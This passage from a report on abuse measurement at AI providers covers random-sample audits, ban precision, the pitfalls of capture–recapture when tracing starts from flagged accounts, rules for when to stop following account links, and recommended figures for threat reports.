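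The estimates can also change when the amount of abuse stays the same. Instagram's figure for adult nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the rise to changes in reviewer training and procedures. Stricter gambling rules slightly raised YouTube's rate in 2025, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

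For very rare violations, Meta publishes only an upper limit. If reviewers check n random accounts and find no abusers, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. A provider that found no bioweapons work in 10,000 random accounts could say only that it probably occurs in fewer than 300 accounts per million. Random audits therefore work better for measuring common abuse, such as scams, than the rarest and most dangerous kinds.

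An AI provider would also have to choose whether to sample accounts or conversations. Accounts are the right unit for comparison with tracing, which finds accounts. Sampling conversations gives more weight to heavy users, so it better measures how much of the service's activity is abusive. Meta leaves private messages out of its estimates, but nearly everything an AI provider could sample is private. Conversations under zero-retention agreements are not available, so the provider should state what share of its traffic the estimate leaves out.

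Platforms can also use samples to measure wrongful enforcement. Meta's *Precision* describes an estimate of the share of removed content that broke the rules, which was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. An AI provider could have fresh reviewers check 400 random bans that began with a link and 400 that began with a classifier. Unlike appeals, these samples would include users who never complain. If precision were about 90%, each sample would estimate it to within three percentage points.

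The error rate depends heavily on the choice of denominator. Meta reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in a quarter, which is different from the share of its removals that were wrong. If a provider bans 10,000 of its million users, 1,000 of them by mistake, it has wrongly banned 0.1% of its users, but 10% of its bans are wrong.

### Why the overlap between searches misleads

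Capture–recapture looks like a cheaper way to estimate total abuse. Ecologists who want to know how many fish are in a lake catch some, mark them and release them, then catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch has marks, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. With n1 animals in the first batch, n2 in the second and m in both, the estimated total is:

N = n1 × n2 / m

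If a classifier finds 50 abusers, users report 100, and five are on both lists, the estimated total number of abusers is 50 × 100 / 5, or 1,000. This works only if being on one list does not change the chance of being on the other.

Tracing breaks that condition because it starts from accounts that monitoring has flagged. In the earlier example, monitoring found 50 of 1,000 abusers and tracing found another 148. If the provider counts the 50 index accounts as part of the traced groups, tracing's list has 198 accounts, including all 50 from monitoring. The formula then gives 50 × 198 / 50 = 198, which is the number of abusers already found. If the provider leaves the index accounts out, the lists may have no accounts in common, and the formula gives no answer.

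Comparing the traced accounts with a new round of flags helps only partly, because a classifier tends to flag the same kinds of account again. If the new round finds 50 abusers and 25 of them are among the 198 traced accounts, the estimated total is 396 abusers, still far below 1,000.

*Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) describes the same problem in counts of drug users. When the police refer people to treatment, those people appear on both lists. The paper calls them "precaptured", since their presence on both lists is no evidence of how many others exist. More elaborate statistics did not solve the problem. English records of treatment, arrests and probation contained 192,551 people who used heroin or crack cocaine. Four models fitted the overlaps perfectly, but their estimates of the total ranged from 288,000 to 927,000.

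Jones and colleagues recommend recording who referred whom, and when, so that analysts can remove the referrals. A provider can easily log every route by which it reached an account. But even without referrals, the standard method assumes that nobody joins or leaves the population, which is one of six conditions in *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*. Abusers violate this condition because they open new accounts all the time.

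A better solution is to replace one of the lists with a random sample. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025) used this design in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* to count breast cancer recurrences among 1,029 patients in Atlanta. Hospital reports had identified 64 recurrences. Staff examined the records of 200 randomly chosen patients and found 31 recurrences, 12 of them already known. The 188 sampled patients without a known recurrence therefore included 19 new cases, or about 10%. Applying that rate to all 965 patients without a known recurrence adds about 97.5, for an estimated total of 161.5.

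The 95% interval was 130 to 204, compared with 113 to 206 using the random sample alone and 120 to 263 using capture–recapture. The method works no matter how biased the hospital reports are, because the random sample measures what they missed.

In the worked example, a random sample of 10,000 accounts would include about two of the 198 known abusers and eight new ones. The estimated total is again about 1,000, with an interval from roughly 540 to 1,770. This interval is only slightly narrower than the sample alone would give, because the provider already knew of so few abusers. The provider can also estimate tracing's coverage, since the 148 abusers it found are about 15% of the estimated total. The true share is probably between 8% and 27%.

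The sample has to be independent of the provider's other searches. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) recommends choosing the sample only after routine testing has closed, so that being chosen cannot affect whether someone takes a routine test. A provider could likewise wait until the end of the month, then sample from all accounts active that month, including those it has banned.

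### When to stop following links

Reviewers should stop following links when the latest ring of accounts yields less than the classifier's queue. Suppose the queue yields 5%, and reviewers work outwards from an index case:

| Ring | Accounts | Abusers | Yield of this ring | Yield of all rings so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same payment card | 10 | 8 | 80% | 80% |
| Same device | 40 | 8 | 20% | 32% |
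| Same IP address | 150 | 6 | 4% | 11% |
| Same public software | 800 | 4 | 0.5% | 2.6% |

They should stop after the IP addresses, or partway through them if the low yield is already clear, even though the average yield is still 11%. Reviewing the next 800 accounts would find only four abusers, while 800 reviews from the queue would find about 40. Malaria teams face the same decision when they choose how far to extend their work around a patient's house, as in the village simulations by Parker and colleagues.

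A few innocent accounts in a row are weak evidence that a ring is exhausted. If 5% of accounts are abusive, 20 consecutive reviews will find nothing 36% of the time. Past traces can steady the estimate. Suppose links through shared devices have yielded 12% in the past. The provider could treat that history as 25 reviews that found three abusers, and update it as new results arrive:

estimated yield = (3 + abusers found) / (25 + accounts reviewed)

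If the reviewers find no abusers, the estimate drops below 5% after 36 accounts, and they should return to the queue. Finding one abuser extends the search to 56 accounts. The figure of 25 is a choice, and a smaller number would make reviewers stop searching sooner.

Reviewers may reasonably continue longer if the index case involved violence or weapons. They should also check a few randomly chosen accounts beyond the stopping point, because a type of link that was useless last year may become useful when abusers change their methods.

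### What a threat report should publish

A reader could compare tracing with monitoring if providers published these figures for each reporting period:

- the number of index cases, and how many came from classifiers, random audits, user reports and outside tips
- the number of linked accounts found and reviewed, by broad type of link
- how many of the reviewed accounts were abusive, how many were innocent, and how many reviewers could not decide
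- how many of the abusive accounts monitoring had already flagged
- the yield of the classifier's queue at the point where reviewers stopped
- an estimate of total abuse from a random sample, with its interval and any traffic it leaves out
- the share of bans that a second review found to be wrong, separately for tracing and monitoring
- the number of separate operators as well as accounts, where investigators can tell
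- any changes to the rules, the definition of abuse or the training of reviewers

The number of innocent accounts is the most important addition to current reports, because nobody can calculate tracing's yield without it.

Some of these figures could help abusers. If a provider revealed that shared devices had a yield of 40% and payment cards 2%, operators would start buying more devices. The provider could avoid this by publishing only combined totals for all link types and giving the breakdown to an outside auditor.
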